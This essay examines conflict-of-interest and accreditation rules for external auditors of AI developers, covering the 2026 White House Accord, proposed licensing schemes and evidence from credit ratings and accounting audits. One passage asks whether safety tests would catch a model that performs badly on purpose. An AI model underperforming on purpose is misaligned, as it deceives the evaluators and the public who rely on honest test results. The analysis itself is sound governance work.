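# Revocable accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors

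## Who audits AI developers, and who approves the auditors

In AI auditing, an outside body checks how an AI developer builds, tests and safeguards its models. The people who do this are called assessors. Some work at nonprofit research groups that test models for dangerous abilities, and others at accounting or cybersecurity firms that examine a company's internal controls. An audit, in the narrower sense, is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard by someone with access to non-public information.

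AI developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. As in financial audits and credit ratings, this gives an auditor who wants the next contract a reason to go easy on the client. Some remedies limit the ties auditors may have with the companies they audit. Others give a higher body the power to approve auditors, inspect them and revoke approval if their work is bad enough.

In the United States, these questions gained a deadline on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,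 and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

Each company committed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyber and biological risks and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Finally, an independent board committee will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

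None of this is law. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted, however, that Congress or regulators might one day turn the four layers into legal requirements.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, announce a roadmap for its technical controls and hire an external auditor, though the auditor has no deadline for completing any work. By January 31, 2027, each company must set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

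The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs a standard to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each company will write the ones its own auditor applies.

The wording also changed slightly. Under the accord, companies "partner with" an "auditor or evaluator", while under the White House's December statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "hire an external auditor". A nonprofit that takes no fee fits the first phrase better than the second. The statement was a post on X, so the difference probably shouldn't be given much weight, but a company that wanted to meet its deadline with an ordinary commercial contract could cite the later wording.

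The larger gap is that neither text settles who may do the work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define a qualified assessor, specify what independence requires or set out a procedure for conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. Her example, which the accord doesn't rule out, is a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report on controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the remedy she favors, but anyone can check her description of the gap against a single page of text.

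Eleven days before the signing, a definition was already available in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside AI companies, signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the assessor or have other significant commercial business with it. The assessor should accept no payment that depends on its findings and should keep full editorial control of its report. These terms are fairly demanding, but they still allow a developer to choose the assessor and pay it a flat fee.

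One signatory, Anthropic, has published its own criteria. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that people from METR, a nonprofit group that assesses the most advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access", and that METR would make its findings public. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic wrote these criteria for its own use, and another signatory could adopt looser ones, or none, and still comply with the accord.

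### The chain of oversight

A full oversight system has five parties: the developer, the assessor, an accreditor that supervises assessors, the government that backs the accreditor, and the people who rely on the final report. Useful questions about each relationship between these parties are who selects whom, who pays, who sees the findings and who can punish.

The developer selects and pays the assessor. If the managers who built the controls also choose who tests them, they can pick someone agreeable. A board committee that had no role in building the controls has less reason to do so. Under the accord, a board committee oversees the external auditor and receives the auditor's reports, but the published commitments don't reserve the hiring decision for that committee. The four layers also don't include a duty to publish. METR's findings on Anthropic will become public because the two organizations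 agreed to that.

The wrong party has the power to punish. An assessor who finds a serious problem can only report it, and resign if the company ignores the report, while the developer can drop the assessor and hire someone else. Desai describes the case where this matters most, in which an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability in a frontier model and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. Whether the evaluator resists then depends on its finances and scruples, unless someone oversees it.

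An accreditor, which may be a private or public body, decides which assessors may practice. It can inspect an assessor's working files, which customers and the public never see. It can also end an assessor's right to practice, which makes it the only party besides the client with direct power over the assessor. Many accreditors charge fees to the bodies they accredit. This creates the same conflict of interest as when clients pay their assessors, but in a milder form, because an accreditor with many fee-payers can better afford to lose one.

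The next link in the chain is government, which can create the accreditor or recognize an existing one, appoint its leaders and decide how it is funded. Congress built a chain of this kind for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act made the audit committee of each listed company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect audit firms, with power to revoke a registration, and funded the board mainly through a levy on listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's members and approved its budget. Despite these controls, audited companies continued to pay their own auditors.

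The people who use the report don't choose the assessor. They include business customers, investors, insurers and regulators, and for frontier AI, more or less everyone else. They see only what the developer or the assessor releases, and the most they can usually do about a bad report is take their business elsewhere or sue. They can also misread a good report. Desai notes that if major risks fell outside the assessor's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

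Unlike this chain, the accord has no accreditor, only a developer, an assessor and a set of readers. The government's role is informal. Its task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, agreed the dates with the companies and may well ask in January whether they met them, but it has no power under the accord to approve or reject an auditor.

### Certificates, accreditation and the scope of an audit

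An assessor certifies a developer or a product, and an accreditor accredits the assessor, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. A certification firm can examine a developer and certify that the developer's management system meets the standard. An accreditation body such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board can examine the certification firm and confirm that it is fit to issue such certificates. Accreditation is a license when a government grants it and nobody may lawfully do the work without it.

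A buyer learns little from a rigorous certification scheme if nobody has checked the firm that applies it. Desai welcomes a recent joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (the organization behind AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents). It combines SOC 2, the accountants' standard examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. She adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results by themselves, because assessors still have to show that they are competent and independent.

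A second distinction is what the assessor judges. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses some threshold. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards before release if the score passes a certain level. In a compliance audit, an assessor would take the framework as given and check whether the company ran the tests on time, recorded the scores honestly and added the safeguards when required.

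The other job is to judge whether the framework is any good. The auditor has to decide whether the threshold is in a sensible place, whether the test would catch a model that performs badly on purpose or one that becomes more capable once a user connects it to other software, and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. These questions require deep technical knowledge and leave much more room for dispute, since there is no settled standard. They are also presumably the ones the public cares about. A developer with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit, and may pass more easily because it has promised less.

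The accord's phrase "operating as intended" points toward compliance, because the intentions are the company's own. In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, the auditor measures a company's controls against criteria that the AICPA wrote, so the company at least doesn't set its own standard. The accord has no such outside criteria. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and formulate shared standards, which might eventually provide criteria, although the same six companies would write them.

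Some assessors already go beyond checking compliance and test the developer's argument about risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks of building those models. Under the accord, though, both this kind of work and a narrow check of whether a monitoring tool was switched on would count as the external assessment.

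### Where the idea of licensed assessors comes from

The proposal to replace accreditation with a government license predates the current bills. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set it out in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, and developed it in 2023 in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody outside.

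One proposal is a regulatory market, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a tolerable level of accidents. Private regulators then apply for licenses by showing that their methods can deliver those outcomes. The government requires every developer to hire one of these regulators, but the developer chooses which. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive ways to reach the required outcomes. The government can suspend or revoke their licenses to discourage them from competing by enforcing the requirements loosely.

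Compared with the accord, the scheme changes less than one might expect:

| | White House Accord | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act as assessor | Anyone the company regards as independent | Only bodies with a government license |
| Who selects | The developer | The developer, from the licensed bodies |
| Who pays | The developer, where there is a fee | The developer |
| Who sees the findings | The board committee, and the public if the parties publish | The developer, and the government as far as it needs to check outcomes |
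| Who can punish a lax assessor | Nobody with formal power to do so | The government, through the license |

The developer still selects and pays the regulator, so the scheme depends on the last row, and on whether the government can tell a lax regulator from an efficient one. It can for some products. The 2019 paper's example was commercial drones whose AI systems an attacker might fool, and drone crashes can be counted. But frontier AI safety is mostly concerned with catastrophes that are rare or have never happened, so a regulator that approves everything might have the same clean record as a careful one for years. The government would then have to judge private regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

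Fathom, a US nonprofit, took up the idea and promoted it as legislation. It calls the licensed private body an independent verification organization, or IVO. Fathom's model differs from Clark and Hadfield's mainly in being voluntary. The incentive for developers to seek verification is legal, typically a safe harbor that shields verified developers from some lawsuits. Making verification optional somewhat weakens the government's leverage, because if the license conditions push IVOs to be very strict, developers can forgo verification instead of looking for a more lenient IVO.

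### Three attempts at a law

California's SB 813 was the first prominent attempt. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 with Fathom's backing. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify developers that applied. Certified developers would have gained a defense against some claims for harm. The bill failed.

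Connecticut went further. Its legislature has enacted a pilot, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations. With so few approved bodies, a developer that dislikes one verdict has few others to turn to for a better one. But withdrawing approval from one of five would remove a fifth of the supply, and the state might hesitate to do it for that reason. The pilot should eventually produce a record of how government-approved AI verifiers behave, which the debate has lacked, but not in time to guide companies that are hiring auditors this month.

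The most ambitious of the three is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced in the US House in July 2026. It covers developers that meet certain thresholds. The bill provides for two kinds of outside check, a lighter compliance audit and a heavier assessment by a federally licensed IVO, and includes provisions on the independence of these assessors. If it became law, a federal authority would license assessors, a role the accord leaves unfilled.

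As of early December 2026, the bill is still before the House. Both chambers need to act on it, and if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is December 31, 2026, three days before this Congress ends.

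## How payment by the client can loosen an assessor's standards

Licensing AI auditors wouldn't by itself end their conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers under the leading proposals.

Payment by the client can loosen an assessor's standards in three ways. An assessor may knowingly soften a report to keep a client. A developer may collect several honest reports and publish only the most favorable. An assessor who is trying to be fair may also read the evidence in the client's favor without noticing. All three can happen at once, but a rule that prevents one may have no effect on the others.

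### Softening a report to keep a client

A company that wants to sell bonds pays a credit rating agency to grade them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the temptation this creates for the agency. In the model, a company sells an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, while bad ones default with probability p. A rating agency posts its fee, runs a test that gives the right answer with probability e, and shows the company the rating it proposes. The company then decides whether to buy the rating. If it refuses, investors see no rating and the agency earns nothing.

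The company never buys a bad rating, because a bad rating only lowers the price it can charge. An agency whose test comes out badly therefore earns a fee only if it lies and reports "good". The risk to its reputation discourages it from lying. In the model, investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, which costs it future profits worth R. After a bad test result, the investment really is bad with probability e and then defaults with probability p, so a lie costs e × p × R on average. The agency rates everything "good" if the fee is higher than that and tells the truth if the fee is lower.

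The most an agency can charge depends on who reads its ratings. In the model, sophisticated investors see through an inflated rating while trusting ones take it at face value, so the company will pay for inflation only if enough investors are trusting. Bolton and his coauthors conclude that inflation is more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose inflated ratings. They also find that agencies are more lenient with large or repeat clients, who are worth more to them.

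An AI auditor's contract usually won't look like this. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, for instance, rule out any payment that depends on the findings. In the ratings model, a fee paid upfront does remove the agency's reason to inflate. But an auditor on a flat fee still wants next year's contract, so the temptation survives in a weaker form. For that auditor, a simple condition captures most of the problem. Strictness pays as long as

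s × V < d × r × L

Here s is how much being strict raises the chance of losing the client, and V is what the client is worth to the assessor. On the other side, d is the chance that someone detects leniency, r is the chance that detection leads the accreditor to revoke the assessor's license, and L is what the license is worth.

As a made-up example, suppose strictness adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing a client worth $10 million. The expected loss from strictness, s × V, is then $4 million. Suppose also that leniency has a 10% chance of being discovered, that the accreditor always revokes when it is, and that the license is worth $50 million. The expected loss from leniency is then 0.1 × 1 × $50 million, or $5 million, so strictness is better for the assessor by $1 million. If the accreditor revokes only half the time, the expected loss from leniency falls to $2.5 million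 and leniency becomes the better choice. The two losses are equal when the chance of revocation after discovery is 80%, which would be hard for any regulator to achieve.

The condition leaves out lawsuits, conscience and the damage a scandal does even when the license survives, all of which favor strictness. But it also understates the incentive to be lenient in a few ways. First, V covers more than this year's fee. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "low-balling", in which an audit firm offers an initial discount to build a relationship that pays off later through higher fees or other services. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 70% of the major accounting firms' profits, so an auditor who angered a client could lose much more than the audit.

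The condition also treats the assessor as a single decision-maker. A large firm can afford to lose a client, but the career of the partner in charge of that client may depend on one or two accounts, while the loss of the firm's license would fall on everyone in it. For the person who signs the report, V may outweigh L even if the firm as a whole has every reason to be strict.

Moore and his coauthors cite research showing that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a guaranteed loss and a chance of a larger one. An auditor who expects to lose the client by being strict is in roughly that position, because being lenient keeps the client but risks the license. The threat of revocation may therefore be too weak if the expected loss from it only just exceeds the client's value.

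### Shopping for the best report

A developer can get a biased result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors, working independently, would each pass a borderline model with probability 0.3. A developer that hires one of them has a 30% chance of a pass. If it hires all three, the chance that they all fail the model is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the developer has about a 66% chance of getting at least one pass. It can then publish that report and withhold the others. With five assessors, the chance of at least one pass rises to 83%.

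This also makes a pass less informative. Suppose each assessor would pass a sound model with probability 0.9. If developers hire one assessor, the sound model is three times as likely to pass as the borderline one. If they hire three and publish the best result, the sound model passes almost every time and the borderline one passes two times in three, so the ratio drops to about 1.5. A customer who doesn't know about the other reports will put about twice as much weight on the certificate as they should.

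Opinion shopping gets worse when the thing being judged is complicated. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why an upward bias in ratings appeared only in the years before the financial crisis, even though bond issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. They assumed that every agency makes an unbiased forecast. When an asset is simple, the forecasts are close together and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. As assets become more complex, the forecasts spread out, and the highest can be far too optimistic.

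If assessors' errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three honest scores will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, so doubling the disagreement among assessors doubles the bias. Opinion shopping would therefore do little harm in a compliance audit, where honest assessors should mostly agree, and much more harm in an assessment of whether a safety framework is adequate.

Readers can protect themselves if they know that a developer has shopped around for an assessor, but they usually don't know. Bolton and his coauthors quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged that there was a lot of ratings shopping and said the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals."

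Frontier AI developers will probably shop around for favorable verdicts less than bond issuers do. A serious assessment takes time and requires access to information that developers guard closely, so commissioning three is much more trouble than asking for three bond ratings. Assessors may also share benchmarks and methods, in which case their verdicts won't be independent. If they always agreed, a developer would gain nothing by hiring more of them.

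A developer can shop for a favorable assessor without paying for a second report. It can read what each assessor has published and hire the one whose methods would suit its model. It can also hint that it might switch. Paying assessors upfront doesn't solve the problem. In the ratings model, the advantage of shopping disappears only if every rating an issuer requests must also be disclosed. Bolton and colleagues concede that even this rule can cover only explicit shopping, because a quiet choice made beforehand leaves no unpublished report to disclose.

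Over time, clients who shop for lenient assessors can also change which assessors survive. Assessors who are more lenient, perhaps because they believe the risks are low, will get more contracts and hire more staff, while strict ones will shrink or leave the business. Standards across the market could fall a long way without anyone changing their mind or doing anything dishonest.

### Bias without intent

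A third group of researchers thinks that most bad audits involve neither lying nor shopping. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that bias usually enters while the auditor is still making sense of the evidence. In their view, the profession's ethics rules mistakenly assume that an auditor first forms an accurate judgment and then decides whether to report it honestly.

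Their main evidence came from experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants read the case materials, took the role of plaintiff or defendant, predicted what an impartial judge had awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did, although both sides had read the same documents and neither could influence the judge.

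The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They paid people for accurate predictions and had them write an essay arguing the other side's case, but neither had a measurable effect. They also explained the bias in detail and tested whether participants had understood it. Participants became convinced their opponents would be biased, but still thought they themselves wouldn't be.

Telling participants their role only after they had read the materials did help: the bias shrank substantially, and nearly all the pairs settled quickly. This suggests that people who already know whose side they are on interpret evidence differently as they take it in, and an auditor always knows who the client is before seeing any evidence.

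Participants in these studies mostly played litigants, who are supposed to take sides, so the studies don't show that professional auditors behave the same way. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a statistically significant difference (p = .037).

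The effect is modest and comes from a single study. A second measure, how favorably the auditors would have valued the items themselves, pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. But the manipulation was very weak, with no real client and no money at stake. The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so if anything they were on their guard against bias.

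In two further experiments in the paper, members of the public acted as agents for one side in the sale of a company. In the first, the agents also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and could earn a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure. Their private estimates still favored the side they had represented, which suggests they believed what they had been saying.

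Real clients can put much more direct pressure on auditors. Queen's University's Smith School of Business describes a later study in which highly experienced auditors dealt with a client in merger talks. In one version, the client's managers only asked the auditors to consider their proposed adjustments in light of the talks, while in another they told the auditors to waive any further adjustments and linked their continued engagement to the merger. The researchers found that pressure from the client and from the auditors' own firm each reduced how closely the auditors examined aggressive accounting.

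*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), which the accounting professor James R. Martin has summarized, gives three reasons why auditing is especially prone to this kind of bias. Accounting is full of ambiguous questions, and people resolve ambiguity in their own favor. Auditors grow attached to clients who can fire them. They also mostly approve or reject someone else's figures, and people accept a self-serving claim from others more readily than they would make it themselves. The 2010 experiment tested something close to this last point by having some auditors work out their own valuation before judging the client's, but this made no difference.

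AI assessment is at least as vulnerable to most of this. The ambiguity is greater than in accounting because there is no settled standard for what makes a model safe enough. An assessor who reviews a developer's own risk report is also responding to an argument the developer has framed. A harsh report would hurt people the assessor may be working near, while a lenient one would hurt strangers.

Small concessions can build on each other, in what Moore, Tetlock and their coauthors call "moral seduction". In the first year of their example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean admitting that the previous year's decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth,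 the auditor and the client are both covering it up. An AI assessor might similarly start by accepting a good excuse for one skipped test and end up helping a client hide violations.

If this account is right, the strictness condition has a serious weakness, because the threat of revocation works only on assessors who know they are being lenient. An assessor who sincerely thinks the report is fair has no reason to change it, whatever the penalty. Unintended leniency is also harder to prove, because an assessor with no bad intentions won't have written incriminating emails. This lowers d, and also r if the accreditor must show intent before revoking.

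Penalties can still help when auditors don't notice their own bias. A firm that fears losing its license can assign a second team to challenge the first, even if nobody on either team feels biased. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on the Enron account. They might have listened if the firm had faced a larger penalty, which is more realistic than expecting auditors to notice their own bias.

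### What more competitors would change

Competition among assessors makes leniency more attractive because the buyer is the company under assessment. If a developer can choose among ten assessors instead of two, it can replace a strict one more easily, so s goes up. Each assessor also has a smaller share of the market, which makes its license worth less, so L goes down.

If new entrants raise s from 0.4 to 0.6 and cut L from $50 million to $25 million, and the other earlier numbers stay the same, strictness costs the assessor $6 million in expected business and leniency only $2.5 million, even if the accreditor always revokes.

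Price competition alone wouldn't do this. If fees fell by half, the client and the license would both lose half their value, so the comparison wouldn't change. The number of clients an assessor has does matter. If every client is worth the same amount and the license is worth all of them together, the condition simplifies to s < d × r × n, where n is the number of clients (five in the original example).

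That is a problem for frontier AI because it has so few developers. Suppose one assessor served all six of the accord's signatories. If d were 0.1 and revocation were certain, the assessor would stay strict as long as strictness added less than 60 percentage points to the risk of losing a client. If three assessors had two signatories each, the limit would be only 20 points. Assessors with plenty of other licensed work would have more to lose, so the real limits should be higher, but a market with several specialist verifiers and half a dozen customers still looks fragile.

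The ratings model supports the same conclusion for a slightly different reason. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another opinion to choose from. Bolton and his coauthors found that, under a broad range of assumptions, a market with two agencies was less efficient than a market with one. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's future profits depend on its conduct, the market with one agency was always more efficient.

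Competition doesn't always loosen standards. In an earlier model by the same three economists, banks advised customers about the banks' own products, and competition made the advice more honest because each bank needed to distinguish its products from the others. More assessors could help in AI as well. Clark and Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets, note that rivals have a reason to watch one another and expose cheating, which would raise d. A government may also find it easier to revoke a license when other assessors are available, which would raise r. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether it helps developers escape strict assessors more than it helps regulators catch lenient ones.

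### The argument for a race to the top

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) expect competition to raise standards. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report on a February 2026 workshop, says that because IVOs compete to provide assurance, "the system drives a race to the top on evaluations."

Current evaluations often test a model on a handful of prompts, but many real failures emerge only after long conversations, so better tests are needed. Clark and Hadfield hope that a paying market would draw safety experts out of the AI companies and into new firms that sell their expertise. A firm that found a faster or more accurate test could win customers from its rivals. The government could then concentrate on supervising perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

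The other part is about reputation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that each verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would build a track record and so have an incentive to excel. Developers wouldn't want to work with a verifier known to be incompetent, and the Commerce Department could revoke the license of any that did biased or shoddy work.

Reputation rewards strictness, though, only if someone values a strict verifier's approval. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, names several candidates. Insurers could charge verified developers less. Businesses and government agencies could refuse to buy from unverified ones. Courts could treat verification as evidence of care. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed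 IVO, unless the other side proved otherwise.

Suppose that a certificate from a respected verifier saves a developer $20 million in insurance and wins it new customers, while one from a lenient verifier is worth almost nothing. A developer with good safety practices would then choose the respected verifier, even at a higher price, because passing would set it apart from careless rivals. Readers of the certificates would soon become suspicious of any developer that had chosen the lenient one. Strictness would attract clients, so s in the strictness condition would become negative. Assessors would have a reason to be rigorous even if nobody ever revoked a license.

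This could happen, but only if the people who use the reports can tell a rigorous assessment from a lax one and reward the rigorous one. Telling them apart is hard. Catastrophes are too rare for readers to learn much from a verifier's record, so readers would have to look at its methods, and few customers can judge whether a test for biological risk is any good. Most would be like the trusting investors in the ratings model. Insurers are probably best placed to learn the difference, since they lose money if they get it wrong.

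The second requirement can fail even if everyone knows which verifiers are strict. If a court or procurement office gives the same credit for a certificate from any licensed IVO, a developer gains nothing there by choosing a stricter one. Something similar happened with credit ratings. In the 1930s, US regulators began to use ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold, and later rules in other parts of finance relied on ratings too. Issuers then needed a good rating to sell to many large buyers, whether or not those buyers thought it was accurate. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy described issuers as buying a "regulatory license".

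Clark and Hadfield are more cautious here than Fathom. They want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, and they warn that without strong oversight, regulators may compete only by lowering standards. King expects developers to complain about verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but these complaints don't give anyone a reason to be strict, because a developer might want a quick and capable verifier and still prefer one that is likely to approve its systems.

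For now, the rewards are mostly hypothetical. Panelists at Fathom's own workshop said industry demand for independent assurance wasn't yet strong enough, largely because it lacked visibility. The White House's deadline will increase demand, but a company can meet the deadline as easily with a lenient auditor as with a strict one.

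## Evidence from industries where the assessed company pays

Bond issuers, car owners and factory managers have paid for their own assessments for decades, and researchers have looked for the leniency that theory predicts. Leniency is hard to identify because a favorable verdict may be correct. The most convincing studies compare verdicts on the same company from assessors with different incentives, or check how often companies had problems after passing.

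### Bond ratings once issuers started paying

Until the 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, before and after S&P's change.

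While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. A change in the economy should have moved both agencies' ratings, so the researchers attribute the rise to the new payment system. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and it saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

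Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same two switches and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. After the switches, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those that still charged investors. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits, which suggests that S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. One possible explanation is that a company may share private information with a rating agency it has a contract with.

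Investor-paid ratings are an imperfect benchmark because the investors who pay for them have biases of their own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An upgrade lets some investors set aside less capital when they hold these bonds.

Default records from India help show whether higher ratings reflect leniency or better information. In 2010, India's securities regulator required rating agencies to disclose how much of their revenue from each issuer came from services other than ratings, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) compares the ratings that different agencies gave the same issuer in the same year. An agency that also sold the issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average (a notch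 is one step on the scale, such as from A− to A), and the gap was larger when those services brought in more revenue.

Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought extra services from the rating agency were more likely to default within a year. If the agencies had given these clients higher ratings because of better information about them, the default rates should have been about equal. This is fairly strong evidence of leniency, although it concerns extra services more than the rating fee itself.

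### Complex securities before the 2008 crisis

The market for structured products is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because it had few large clients and its products were hard to judge. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages or other loans and divide the pool into layers called tranches, the safest of which was paid first. The bank needed the top rating, AAA, on as much of the pool as possible.

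Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether agencies favored the issuers that gave them the most business. Their sample was 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it, covering deals from 1999 to 2011. To put the ratings on a common scale, they converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest investors would typically demand. They controlled for the quality of the loans, and they could also control for fixed differences between issuers because issuers divided their business unevenly among agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, the third large agency.

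Agencies gave better ratings to their bigger clients. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business was associated with an improvement in the deal's rating equal to 41% of the sample average. The effect was larger for deals with many tranches, as one would expect if complexity hides leniency. It was also larger during the boom of 2004 to 2006, which fits the ratings model of Bolton and his coauthors.

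All but 52 of the study's 672 deals were European, so it is weaker evidence about the American mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. Issuers may also send more business to agencies that honestly think well of their deals, which would produce a similar pattern even if no agency softened its ratings.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish softening from opinion shopping using data on 2,790 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds, loans or pieces of other structured products. If issuers were shopping among honest agencies, a tranche with two AAA ratings should have been safer than one with a single AAA rating, because it had convinced both agencies. Instead, the AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

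For 716 CDOs, Griffin and his coauthors could also see the assumptions that Moody's and S&P had each fed into their models. The agencies' estimates of how strongly defaults would cluster differed by 57% on average, yet the agencies nearly always gave the same tranches AAA. The agency with the stricter assumptions had closed the gap by granting more AAA than its own model allowed. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P exceeded its model's result by about 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's exceeded its model's result by 3.5%.

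Some of these adjustments might have reflected information that the models left out. But larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, and the agency that had first judged the loans riskier tended to downgrade the CDO further. The agencies seem to have returned to their first opinions once the deals were done. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

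### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated the market for corporate bond ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction, but only from 30% to 36% in finance. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded to competition.

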